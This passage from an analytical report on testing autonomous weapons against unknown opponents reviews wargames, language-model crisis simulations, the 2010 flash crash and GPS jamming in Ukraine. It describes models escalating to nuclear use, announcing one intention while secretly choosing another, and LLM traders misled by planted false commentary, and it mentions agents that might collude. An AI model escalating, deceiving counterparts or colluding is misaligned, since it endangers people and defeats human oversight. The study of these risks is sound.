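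The script also did not allow Purple State's software to misread anything. Some players doubted that it would misread the situation, because wars are rare and a program trained on past data would treat extra reconnaissance flights as routine instead of as the start of an attack. That may be right about a program that estimates probabilities, but it is wrong about Navy B's boat, which follows a fixed rule and accelerates at the radar every time. The players were guessing at an opponent model, as Navy A's analysts do, and the game had no way to test their guess.

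### One game or four hundred

A single wargame can change minds without producing any estimates. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American wargame that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. That one run showed a way for control to fail, shocked the participants, and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control a nuclear war once it had begun.

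Estimating how often something happens takes many runs under controlled conditions. *Experimental Wargaming and Emerging Military Capabilities in the NATO Context* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2020) sets out what makes a wargame an experiment. Other people must be able to repeat the game, and it must not push players towards a particular answer. The organisers must assign players to conditions at random, control the one thing they want to vary and record what everyone does. Millennium Challenge 2002, whose controllers refloated a sunken fleet, would have failed most of these requirements.

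SIGNAL is an online wargame from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, with an abstract map, very little luck and no umpire. Researchers used it to test whether players use nuclear weapons more readily when they have "tailored" ones, such as precise low-yield warheads, as well as the traditional kind. The two main rivals had only traditional nuclear weapons in 209 games and both kinds in another 216. Lakkaraju (2023), in *Experimental Wargaming and Simulations*, reported no significant difference in nuclear use.

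The number of games determines how much a result like this is worth. Suppose that players go nuclear in about half of all games. With $n_1$ games in one condition and $n_2$ in the other, the smallest difference that would count as significant is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n_1}+\frac{0.25}{n_2}}$$

The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for SIGNAL and 36 points for two groups of 14 and 15 people, about the size of those in the CSIS games. The comparison is rough because CSIS asked for ratings instead of counting nuclear wars. SIGNAL's researchers can therefore rule out a large difference when they report none, but there could still be a fairly large difference in nuclear risk where CSIS reports none.

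SIGNAL traded realism for a large sample. Its players moved pieces for invented countries, so the 425 games are better evidence of how people play SIGNAL than of how governments behave. Lakkaraju and Reddie propose checking such games against data on past conflicts, separate survey experiments and simulated players. These checks could show whether a game makes people behave oddly, but the data on past conflicts include hardly any encounters between rival autonomous weapons.

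### Language models take the seats

Hundreds of games with people are expensive, so language models look like an obvious substitute. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run one of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, each copy wrote out its private reasoning and chose up to three actions, not counting messages, from a menu of 27 that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model then described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in a neutral situation, one that followed an invasion and one that followed a cyberattack. They ran each combination of model and situation ten times, for a total of 150 games.

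Rivera and colleagues measured escalation by giving points to each action. A conciliatory step scored −2, keeping things as they were 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear use 60. Each country's average is its escalation score. The weights are a judgement. A country that made thirty conciliatory gestures and launched one nuclear attack would score zero, the same as a country that did nothing. They also calculated the scores with two other sets of weights.

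None of the models significantly reduced the level of conflict over the 14 days in any of the three situations. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Scores in some runs jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when. All the models also tended to build up their armed forces.

Nuclear attacks were rare except with GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one. In the neutral situation, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7% of GPT-4-Base's. One explanation GPT-4-Base generated for an attack was that many countries have nuclear weapons, followed by "We have it! Let's use it." No company would sell GPT-4-Base as an adviser, but its results show how much of the other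 models' restraint came from the later training.

GPT-4's thirty games without a nuclear attack rule out only attack rates above about one game in ten, and only for these prompts. Rivera and colleagues called their work an illustrative proof of concept and warned that the details of the prompts probably affected the results.

Another weakness is that a language model, GPT-3.5, also wrote the consequences of the players' actions in every game. If it tended to describe tense situations as growing more tense, all five models would have escalated partly in response to its descriptions. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, lists this kind of escalation by the umpire among five ways such games can go wrong, since the same kind of program decides both what the players attempt and what happens as a result.

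Rivera and colleagues did not have people play the same game, so they could not tell whether the models were more warlike than officials would be. Lamparth and colleagues could make that comparison because they gave their Taiwan Strait game to three OpenAI models as well as to the experts. One model wrote the discussion for a team of six and then chose the team's actions. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each version of the instructions.

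Like the experts, the models responded to whether China was escalating. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched them on only 10 and 9 actions respectively. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let the autonomous weapon help with targeting more often than the experts did, although all three models also favoured holding fire unless fired upon.

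Small changes in the instructions had odd effects. The president's orders were to protect American service members, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. Adding these orders made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels, perhaps because it gave the first order more weight than the last, as a human officer might. Neither newer model reacted this way.

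The simulated discussions were also unlike real ones. The players made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the models were told to argue. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist, or everyone as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to what the team did.

This would be a serious problem for Navy A if it asked a model to play a hundred different Navy B captains, some cautious and some reckless, to try to cover the range of people it could face. A model that ignored the descriptions would play roughly the same captain every time. Newer models are much more capable and may follow such descriptions better, but Navy A would have to check that before relying on the variety.

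Some critics think replacing human players with language models is a mistake even if the models improve. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model able to mirror human decisions would not capture how weird people are. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, two nuclear policy researchers, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2026 that the data from wargames are fundamentally human data. A game reveals professional habits and attitudes to risk that players may never mention in an interview. On this view, a game without people lacks what it was meant to measure. The objection is weaker when the real decision-maker will be a program.

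People and models can also play each other. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compared an AI and a human version of the US National Security Council in a simulated conflict over Taiwan. The team playing China was willing to move more aggressively against the AI council, partly because the AI council appeared to be minimising confrontation. A player who reliably gives way invites pressure, as in the press-on-or-give-way game described earlier. But the China team consisted of Americans, and the institute warned that they may have attributed their own way of thinking to Beijing.

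In November 2025 the institute reversed this by having defence attachés from NATO countries face an AI-run Russian team in an Arctic crisis. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) explains that the AI followed a weighted model of Russia's priorities and its limits on escalation. This may well be more consistent than asking an American colonel to think like a Russian one, although somebody in the West still chose the weights. Harper's *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (2026) reported in October that American service members are also due to play against an AI-controlled enemy in simulations with drone swarms and carrier groups.

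### Nuclear weapons in 95% of games

The best-known result so far is from Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself. In every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

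By Payne's count, tactical nuclear weapons were used in 20 of the 21 games. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, which ran for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In more than 600 choices, no model took any of the eight options for conceding to its opponent.

The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. The side that chose the less escalatory action therefore normally lost territory, and being the first to use a nuclear weapon against a conventional attack was a quick way to win. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their numerical values, though they could see territory change hands every turn. Escalation did have a drawback, because nuclear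 fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count in the victory conditions.

Another rule made nuclear use more attractive. Threats to destroy the enemy's cities were worth much less territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The rule separated signalling from use, as Payne intended. But it also gave players a reason to make sure one side used a nuclear weapon, if they wanted their gravest threats to count at full value.

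The 95% may also slightly overstate the share of games with a nuclear explosion in battle, though the true share would still be high. Payne counted every option at or above a limited nuclear strike as tactical use, but two of the options above that level are only threats. On three occasions, a state made such a threat before anyone had crossed the nuclear threshold.

The scenarios pushed in the same direction. In one, both leaders learn that the other is about to strike first, and the instructions include the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that launches after reading this may just be following instructions. The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a state took a nuclear-level action, there was a 5–15% chance that the simulation would replace it with a more severe one, without telling the opponent that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of games,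 and two of the three all-out nuclear wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. These figures depend on the accident odds that Payne set.

The change in behaviour between scenarios is more useful than the overall rate. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it lost every game against another model, and it crossed the nuclear threshold in only one of six games. In the eight games where the side with more territory at a fixed turn would win, it crossed the threshold every time and won six. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Still, a tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was safe, and more games of the same kind would have strengthened that conclusion.

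The other models made this mistake during play. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening, and expected at most a demonstration explosion. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won the game. Gemini twice cited the same record of restraint in the final turn before GPT-5.2's side launched an all-out attack. In each case, the player's model of GPT-5.2 fitted its past behavior well, but the situation had changed.

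Payne reports that the models were generally good forecasters, and that Claude's predictions came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time. But 50 points is a wide margin, because Payne's scale places everything from a formal protest to all-out conventional war between 3 and 100. A forecast could confuse border raids with a full mobilisation and still count as accurate. Severe underestimates, the errors most likely to lose a war, were rarer, at 6–11% of predictions depending on the model.

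### Goals, menus and training data

Later in 2026, Dustin League and William Dawson tried to reproduce this kind of escalation in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* and at first couldn't. They put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a border dispute. The AI players set their own aims and could propose any move. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

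League and Dawson suggest that the escalation may come from the objectives in the game. Panda and Reddie had blamed the training data instead. Language models learn about nuclear strategy from writing that is full of threats, deterrence and the logic of fighting a nuclear war, with much less about how leaders calm a crisis. Rivera and colleagues had earlier raised a similar possibility.

| Study | Aims given to the players | Moves | Nuclear use |
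|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | A description of each country's goals, some of them in conflict | Menu of 27 | Rare or absent, except with GPT-4-Base |
| Payne | High stakes for backing down, and victory through territory | Menu of 30 | 20 of 21 games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | None | Anything | Demonstrations only, in the first version |
| League and Dawson, third version | Red must settle the dispute on its own terms | Anything | Yes |

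Each explanation has some support from a comparison that held most other things constant. League and Dawson changed Red's aim, and nuclear weapons appeared. Rivera and colleagues kept the countries' goals the same and changed the model, and nuclear attacks rose from none with GPT-4 to about 7% of actions with GPT-4-Base. The two explanations may well work together, with the goal determining whether a model tries to win and its training determining what it will do to win.

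Neither comparison settles the matter. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base were pretrained on similar text and differ in their later training, so the gap between them is not evidence about the text's effect. A goal and a menu of actions can't be enough to produce near-universal nuclear use, since GPT-4 had both in Rivera's games and never launched a nuclear weapon. Payne's rule awarding territory to the more escalatory side is a plausible additional cause, although his models were also newer.

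League and Dawson admit that they ran each version only a few times and can't tell which difference from Payne's game was responsible. Suppose they ran the second and third versions three times each, and three of the six games went nuclear for reasons unrelated to Red's aim. There would be a 1 in 20 chance that these were exactly the three games in which Red had been told to win. With five runs of each version and five games going nuclear, the chance would be 1 in 252, so a few more runs would fix the first problem.

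A better experiment would run one model through one crisis in four versions, with and without an assigned goal, and with either a menu or a free choice of moves. If nuclear use varied with the goal under both move formats, League and Dawson would be right about the main cause. If it varied with the menu, listing the options would itself be giving players the idea. Two more runs, one with Payne's territory rule and one without, would show how much the scoring contributes.

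To test Panda and Reddie's explanation, researchers could take two copies of a model whose weights are public and train one further on deterrence theory and the other on accounts of crises that ended peacefully. If the two then played the same game differently, that would show that the training text affects how models play. Experienced officials could also play under Payne's rules as a control. If they too used nuclear weapons in most games, that would suggest that the models were responding to the game's incentives much as people do.

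*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixed the first nine rounds of a crisis and let the model choose only the tenth, so that the model's own earlier moves could not affect the result. It then changed only the language of the prompt. A similar design could hold the history constant and change only Red's orders.

### From a simulated president to a patrol boat

None of these models controlled a weapon. Payne's players produced about 780,000 words over 329 turns, or nearly 1,200 words for each side's decision. Navy A's boat has twenty seconds between its warning and its first shot, and its software processes distances, speeds and radar signals. It does not model whether backing down would embarrass its government. A finding that language models readily threaten cities therefore can't be used to estimate how often two boats would open fire, and a government whose boats have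 passed their tests could still act on terrible advice.

A language model's advice could affect the orders that an autonomous boat receives. Lamparth and colleagues asked their models to recommend rules for an autonomous weapon, and a navy could one day ask for the same advice about its patrol boats. If a model suggested a more permissive firing rule as a deadline approached, two opposing boats might both behave as designed and still be more likely to fight. A test of the boats under peacetime orders would not cover this case.

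The behavior of autonomous boats probably depends on goals and circumstances too. Developers who reward a boat only for winning duels have given it something like Red's instruction to settle the dispute on its terms. A control program may behave cautiously in every test but differently when its fuel is low, its radio is silent or its patrol is about to end. GPT-5.2's record is a reason to vary such conditions in testing, though it doesn't show which ones matter for a particular boat.

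Researchers disagree more about why the models escalate than about what to do with games like these. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, argues that abstract games between models offer limited insight into real escalation, and uses more concrete scenarios to explore instead of predict. Matlin argues that a wargame can expose failures but can't serve as a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Matlin's view, ordinary benchmarks won't fill the gap either. That would apply to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which presents a new test of how models answer questions about nuclear policy, because answering a question well is different from dealing with an opponent who reacts to the answer.

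Navy A's most defensible use of a language model is as an easy source of ideas for its red team. It could ask several different models to invent ways of approaching its boat, with as many different aims as possible, and run each approach against the boat's real software. The models would not need to resemble Navy B's officers.

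## Rival automated systems observed in markets and in war

Trading firms' programs have traded with rivals' programs for years without the firms seeing one another's code, and exchanges record what happens. In Ukraine, Russian forces kept adjusting their jammers to defeat guided weapons. Cases like these are evidence of how unfamiliar automated systems affected each other, so researchers can ask whether a test could have revealed those effects beforehand.

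### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time on 6 May 2010, in a volatile market, a large American mutual fund company began using a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of American shares, and the company was selling to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the regulators, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

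High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold much, bought many of the contracts at first. About ten minutes later they began selling forcefully to cut their holdings. The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) explains that this raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The high-frequency traders also passed the same contracts rapidly among themselves, which added volume but no buyers who wanted to keep them. The regulators called this "hot potato" trading, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

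Berman (2010), an SEC adviser, describes in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* how the buy orders ran out. Combined with the official report, his figures give this sequence:

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Buy orders for about 100,000 E-mini contracts are waiting |
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:40 | Buy orders for only 15,000 contracts remain |
| 2:41–2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
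| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:40–3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds go through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

A little algebra shows how the volume rule could feed on itself. Let *B* be the number of contracts that other people would trade in a minute anyway. Suppose that each contract the program sells adds *m* contracts to the total volume, counting the sale itself and any resales. If the program sells *S* contracts a minute, it settles at

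$$S = 0.09\,(B + mS), \qquad\text{so}\qquad S = \frac{0.09\,B}{1 - 0.09\,m}$$

If the fund had tested its program on old trading records, the recorded volume could not have responded to the sales, so *m* would in effect have been zero and the program would have sold 0.09*B* a minute. With an *m* of 6 it sells more than twice as fast, and with an *m* of 10, ten times as fast. Above about 11 there is no steady rate, and sales keep growing until something else stops them. These values of *m* are invented, but a replay of old records would not have shown the loop at any value, however many days it covered.

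The crash did not require any program to malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three days before it and found that high-frequency traders' buying and selling followed prices in the same way throughout. These traders were too small to absorb the fund's sale. Together with the market's other short-term intermediaries, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

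The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms had set their programs to pause in extreme conditions, but at different times and in different ways. Traders later told SEC staff that they couldn't tell whether prices were really falling that fast or their data were wrong, and that either was a good reason to stop. Each firm's caution was sensible, but it left fewer buyers for everyone else. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 a minute later.

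The usual warning signs were also absent. Berman reports that the number of E-mini orders close to the current price was stable for most of the day, and that the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow even during the fall. Orders further from the current price, which fewer people were watching, disappeared first. A tester can make the same mistake by checking whether a boat's radar and engine work but not how much room it has left to turn away.

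### Five years later, a new suspect

In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) lists what he admitted. On the day of the crash, his program kept large sell orders three or four price steps away from the best offer and moved them whenever the market moved. It changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. At their peak, the orders made up 29% of the sell side of the order book. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest fall.

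This resembles the behavioural hacking that Scharre worried about, since Sarao expected other traders to react predictably to orders he never meant to have filled. But he may not have caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, examined every recorded change to the E-mini's orders and found little or no relation between orders as far from the current price as his and later price changes. They concluded that the fund's sale, in an already unsettled market, was enough to explain the crash. They could not rule out that some trading programs looked for signals in orders far from the current price and reacted to Sarao's.

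Sarao did admit to contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. But he had originally faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison, and a judge eventually gave him a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). A defendant in that position has strong reasons to accept the prosecution's account, so his admission is weak evidence about what moved the market. The court also found that he had manipulated the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, only one of which was the day of the flash crash. If his orders contributed to the crash, other conditions must have contributed too.

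Other researchers blame the connections between markets. Traders normally keep the E-mini in line with a fund that tracks the same index by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen found that this link broke down just before the crash. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares whose prices first differed between exchanges were the first to crash. The two researchers estimate that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling while the link was broken. Even so, Yueshen says nobody understands the true cause.

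The role of late data is also disputed. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that a public price feed fell up to 90 seconds behind and prices began to recover immediately after the feed started marking late trades as delayed. They wondered whether stale prices had frightened traders away. Berman had already asked about this, and most firms told the SEC that the delays had hardly affected their trading because they took prices directly from the exchanges.

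Experts can't agree on what caused the May 2010 crash even with records of nearly every order, so a tester in April 2010 would have struggled to know which conditions to include. Heavy message traffic alone would not have been enough to reproduce it. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, another tense day, when the Chicago exchange handled more messages than ever before. Prices followed a similar path that afternoon but did not suddenly collapse.

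Simulations can reproduce the 2010 flash crash now that people know what to look for. Aldrich and colleagues built one in which the danger depends on the ratio of fast traders who use up waiting orders to slower traders who buy for the long term. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) describes another, at a quarter of the market's size, with a seller matched to the one in 2010. It produced a crash and a recovery but not the long period of volatility that followed, because the model did not include traders' lasting nervousness. The modellers started from a known event, as in the reconstruction of 73 Easting. Someone who built such a model in 2009 might well have discovered that a large sale tied to trading volume was dangerous, but could not have learned from it how often such a sale would occur.

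### 18,520 smaller crashes and spikes

Much smaller events of this kind were common. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden jumps. They counted a jump if, in under 1.5 seconds, a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8%. They found 18,520 jumps, at least a dozen per trading day across all the shares they searched. About ten times as many lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000.

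Johnson and colleagues found that the sizes of the market events they studied followed one statistical pattern when the events lasted longer than about a second, but that this pattern broke down for shorter ones. They interpret the change as a shift from trading that involves people to trading by machines alone. For comparison, a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate.

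Their explanation is that traders crowd into the same few rules. In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price movements and picks a rule for responding to them. The number of substantially different rules is $2^{m+1}$. Programs that must act in milliseconds can't study much history, so *m* is small. If *m* is 3, a hundred traders have to share 16 rules, and many buy or sell at the same moment without intending to act together. When traders are crowded, the size of price swings grows in proportion to their number, so four times as many traders produce swings four times as large. If there were enough rules that few traders shared one, the swings would only double.

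Johnson and colleagues' count of 18,520 events is more convincing than their explanation, because they did not know who was behind each trade and they accept that other explanations may fit. A single large order could push a price through ten steps in a few milliseconds with no other program reacting. Finding out how many of the events involved an interaction between programs would require the traders' identities. But the count covers real events over several years, so it gives a rate for sudden price moves of this size, which none of the simulations of the 2010 crash could provide.

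### Traders that are wrong together

Newer trading programs use language models, and the evidence on how they interact still comes mostly from simulation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading situations. After adjusting for how each model responded to the gap between price and true value, they found that the remaining variation in decisions was more similar among more capable models. Being made by the same company had no significant effect on how similar two models were in this respect.

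Similar errors don't cancel out. If *N* traders each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two traders' errors is $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as traders join the market, but the second stays the same. In the experiment, the variance for one model was 0.021, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.010.

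Ross and colleagues then let copies of one model trade a single imaginary share alongside traders who bought and sold at random. At first, the more models there were, the more closely the price followed the share's true value. With neutral market commentary, every order the models placed pushed the price in the right direction. The researchers then replaced this commentary with eight comments per round that all described the displayed value as 25–30% too high. When only language models were trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The share of orders in the right direction fell to 68% for one model, 54% for another and 42% for the third.

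A test with only neutral commentary would have produced a perfect score for direction. But the false commentary was an unusually strong attack because it was unanimous, reached every trader and told them how to trade. Each simulated market also contained copies of just one model. The experiment therefore shows one way a market can fail, but not how often real markets would fail like this.

Evidence from real trading is thinner. *Agentic Trading* (2026) finds no studies of how large numbers of such agents together affect a market, and treats simulation mainly as a way to generate hypotheses. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned in June 2026 that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Her colleague Jonathan Hall added in November that agents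 might collude, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Human traders interviewed for St. Clair's *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (2026) expect to keep their jobs for a while, partly because an agent might go rogue.

### How far a market resembles a battle

Like Navy A and Navy B, trading firms keep their code secret, compete for gains and use machines that act faster than people can follow. Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers still have no access to the specifications of the programs trading in 2010. Even thorough testing of its own program would not have shown a firm how the others would respond to a sale of 75,000 contracts.

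Popular versions of the comparison often simplify the crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an army officer and two academics, states that investigators found high-frequency trading programs to be the crash's primary drivers. Berman, who took part in the investigation, said its analysis did not support the view that these traders directly caused the crash. They "did ride that wave down", he said, and took about as much from the market as they gave it. The program that started the selling was slow and simple by the market's standards, so a military that looks for dangerous behaviour only in its fastest systems might overlook something similar.

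Markets have common rules, including circuit breakers, and someone to enforce them. American regulators could also demand records from all sides. The CFTC assembled the E-mini data in a few weeks because the contract trades on one exchange, whereas the SEC needed a dedicated team and about three months for shares, which trade in many places. After a shooting, Navy A could not order Navy B to hand over its boat's software logs. Navy A would have its own recordings and perhaps some wreckage, and each government would have a motive to blame the other.

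Withdrawing also has opposite effects in the two settings. A trader who stops trading during a crash removes a buyer, which can push prices lower. If either patrol boat turns for home, the encounter usually ends. A navy could therefore make its boat safer by having it retreat whenever its software cannot interpret the situation, even though roughly the same response by trading firms made the crash worse. As in the press-on-or-give-way game, retreating has a drawback, because Navy B could learn to create such situations on purpose.

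The damage can also last longer in war than in markets. Scharre measures a system's damage potential by how hazardous its task is and how long it can go wrong before a person corrects it. In the 2010 flash crash, the sharpest fall lasted about four minutes, and most prices recovered within half an hour. Two boats need twenty seconds to start shooting, and nobody can reverse the result afterward.

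### What jamming did to Excalibur shells

The programs that interacted in the crash stayed the same for the few minutes it lasted. Wars also show what happens over the following weeks, when each side changes its systems in response to the other. The American Excalibur artillery shell is a good example because several sources give numbers. It steers using GPS, whose signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a jammer can drown them out with noise on the same frequencies.

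Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets 70% of the time when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% of the time after six weeks of Russian adaptation. His statement is quoted in Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). The drop raised the average number of shells needed per hit from about 1.4 to about 17.

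The Washington Post, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported a similar but slower collapse. TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* recounts that Excalibur's hit rate fell from more than 50% in early 2023 to below 10% over the next few months. Ukraine stopped using the shells that year, according to the Sun Journal's version of the report. The two accounts give nearly the same final hit rate but differ on how long the decline took. They may cover different units or parts of the front, and jamming was probably much stronger in some places than others.

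Besides Excalibur, jamming seemed to affect JDAMs, which are ordinary bombs fitted with a GPS guidance kit. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* reports that leaked American documents suggested by mid-2023 that jamming was making some of them miss.

Testers could have found the weakness in advance by firing the shell near a strong jammer, since the physics was known, and could have measured how its accuracy fell as the jamming grew stronger. They could not have measured how many jammers Russia would send to the front, how soon its operators would learn to use them against this shell, or which batteries they would affect. Because Russia would determine the level of jamming, a test could only have supported a forecast of the hit rate at a given level.

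### The lifespan of a test result

The Excalibur figures allow a rough estimate of how long a measured hit rate stays useful. Suppose the rate falls by the same proportion each week, and treat a result as out of date once the real rate is half the measured one. If the rate falls from $p_0$ to $p_1$ in a time *t*, it halves every

$$\frac{t}{\log_2 (p_0/p_1)}$$

| Account | Fall in hit rate | Time taken | Time to halve |
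|---|---|---|---|
| Patt | 70% to 6% | Six weeks | 12 days |
| Ukrainian assessments, if "months" means three | 50% to 10% | 13 weeks | 39 days |
| Ukrainian assessments, if it means six | 50% to 10% | 26 weeks | 78 days |

So a result lasted between two weeks and two and a half months. Patt's own rule of thumb, that a new weapon performs at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, is at the short end. The real decline was probably less smooth than this calculation assumes. A battery might have kept its accuracy for a month, then lost most of it on the day a jammer arrived nearby.

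These periods start when the enemy encounters the weapon and begins to respond, not when the weapon is tested. From 2007, American forces fired Excalibur in Iraq and Afghanistan at enemies who could do little to jam it. Its record held up for years, then became useless within weeks or months once the weapon faced a capable opponent. A test result for Navy A's boat could similarly stay accurate for a decade if the boat were never deployed.

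If a navy holds back new software until a war, it will have no evidence beforehand about how the rival will respond to it. Test results also go out of date faster when software is updated often. If Navy B changes its boat's software every month and Navy A takes three months to observe the boat, build a copy and test against it, Navy A will always be testing against an old version.

Drone guidance in Ukraine has kept changing too. Some attack drones now trail an optical fibre that carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Others use machine vision, in which a camera and a small computer keep the drone heading for a chosen target after the link fails. Old tests of jammers are little help against either type. The defender has to test nets, smoke or decoys instead, and the attacker has to test whether a program trained on pictures of tanks still recognises one under a cage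 of netting. Interceptor drones, which chase and ram other drones, can also do very well in trials against targets that fly straight but much worse once targets start making evasive turns.

Manufacturers' hit rates need particular care because they depend on which launches the manufacturer counts. Suppose 100 interceptors take off, 60 find an enemy drone and 42 bring one down. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 70% success rate for interceptors that found a target, while the soldiers who launched them see 42% succeed. If the 40 that found no drone failed because their operators sent them to the wrong place, neither figure separates the machines' failures from the operators' mistakes.

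### What only field data can measure

Field data record how the real opponent behaves, including its mistakes and the behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. Analysts can also use them to estimate *u*, the share of encounters that involve something new, which they can't estimate from in-house tests.

Suppose Navy A has recorded 200 meetings with Navy B's boat and sorted its behaviour into types, ten of which have appeared exactly once. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next meeting brings a new type by dividing the number of types seen once by the number of meetings. Here that is 10/200, or 5%. Surprises should be rare if nearly every type has appeared many times, but if most have appeared only once, Navy A has seen only a small part of what the boat can do.

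The method relies on the next encounter resembling the last 200. It would have failed badly for Excalibur, because a record of the shells fired in the first two weeks would have included hardly any of the jamming that came later.

Field data also arrive late. Market researchers could count 18,520 small crashes and spikes because each did limited damage and trading continued afterwards. Ukrainian gunners could watch a hit rate fall over hundreds of shots and change weapons. By contrast, Navy A would first observe how Navy B's boat responds to a weapon-aiming radar about twenty seconds before its own boat opened fire.

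## How militaries test autonomous weapons against an unknown enemy

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires testing of autonomous weapons before they first meet an enemy. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapons will work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

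This standard is demanding because an adaptive adversary changes its behaviour in response to the weapon. It is also vague, because the directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence". The directive does make the Pentagon's head of research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without a threshold, program managers can claim to have met the standard whether they have shown a failure rate below one in 100 or below one in a million.

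### What Directive 3000.09 requires

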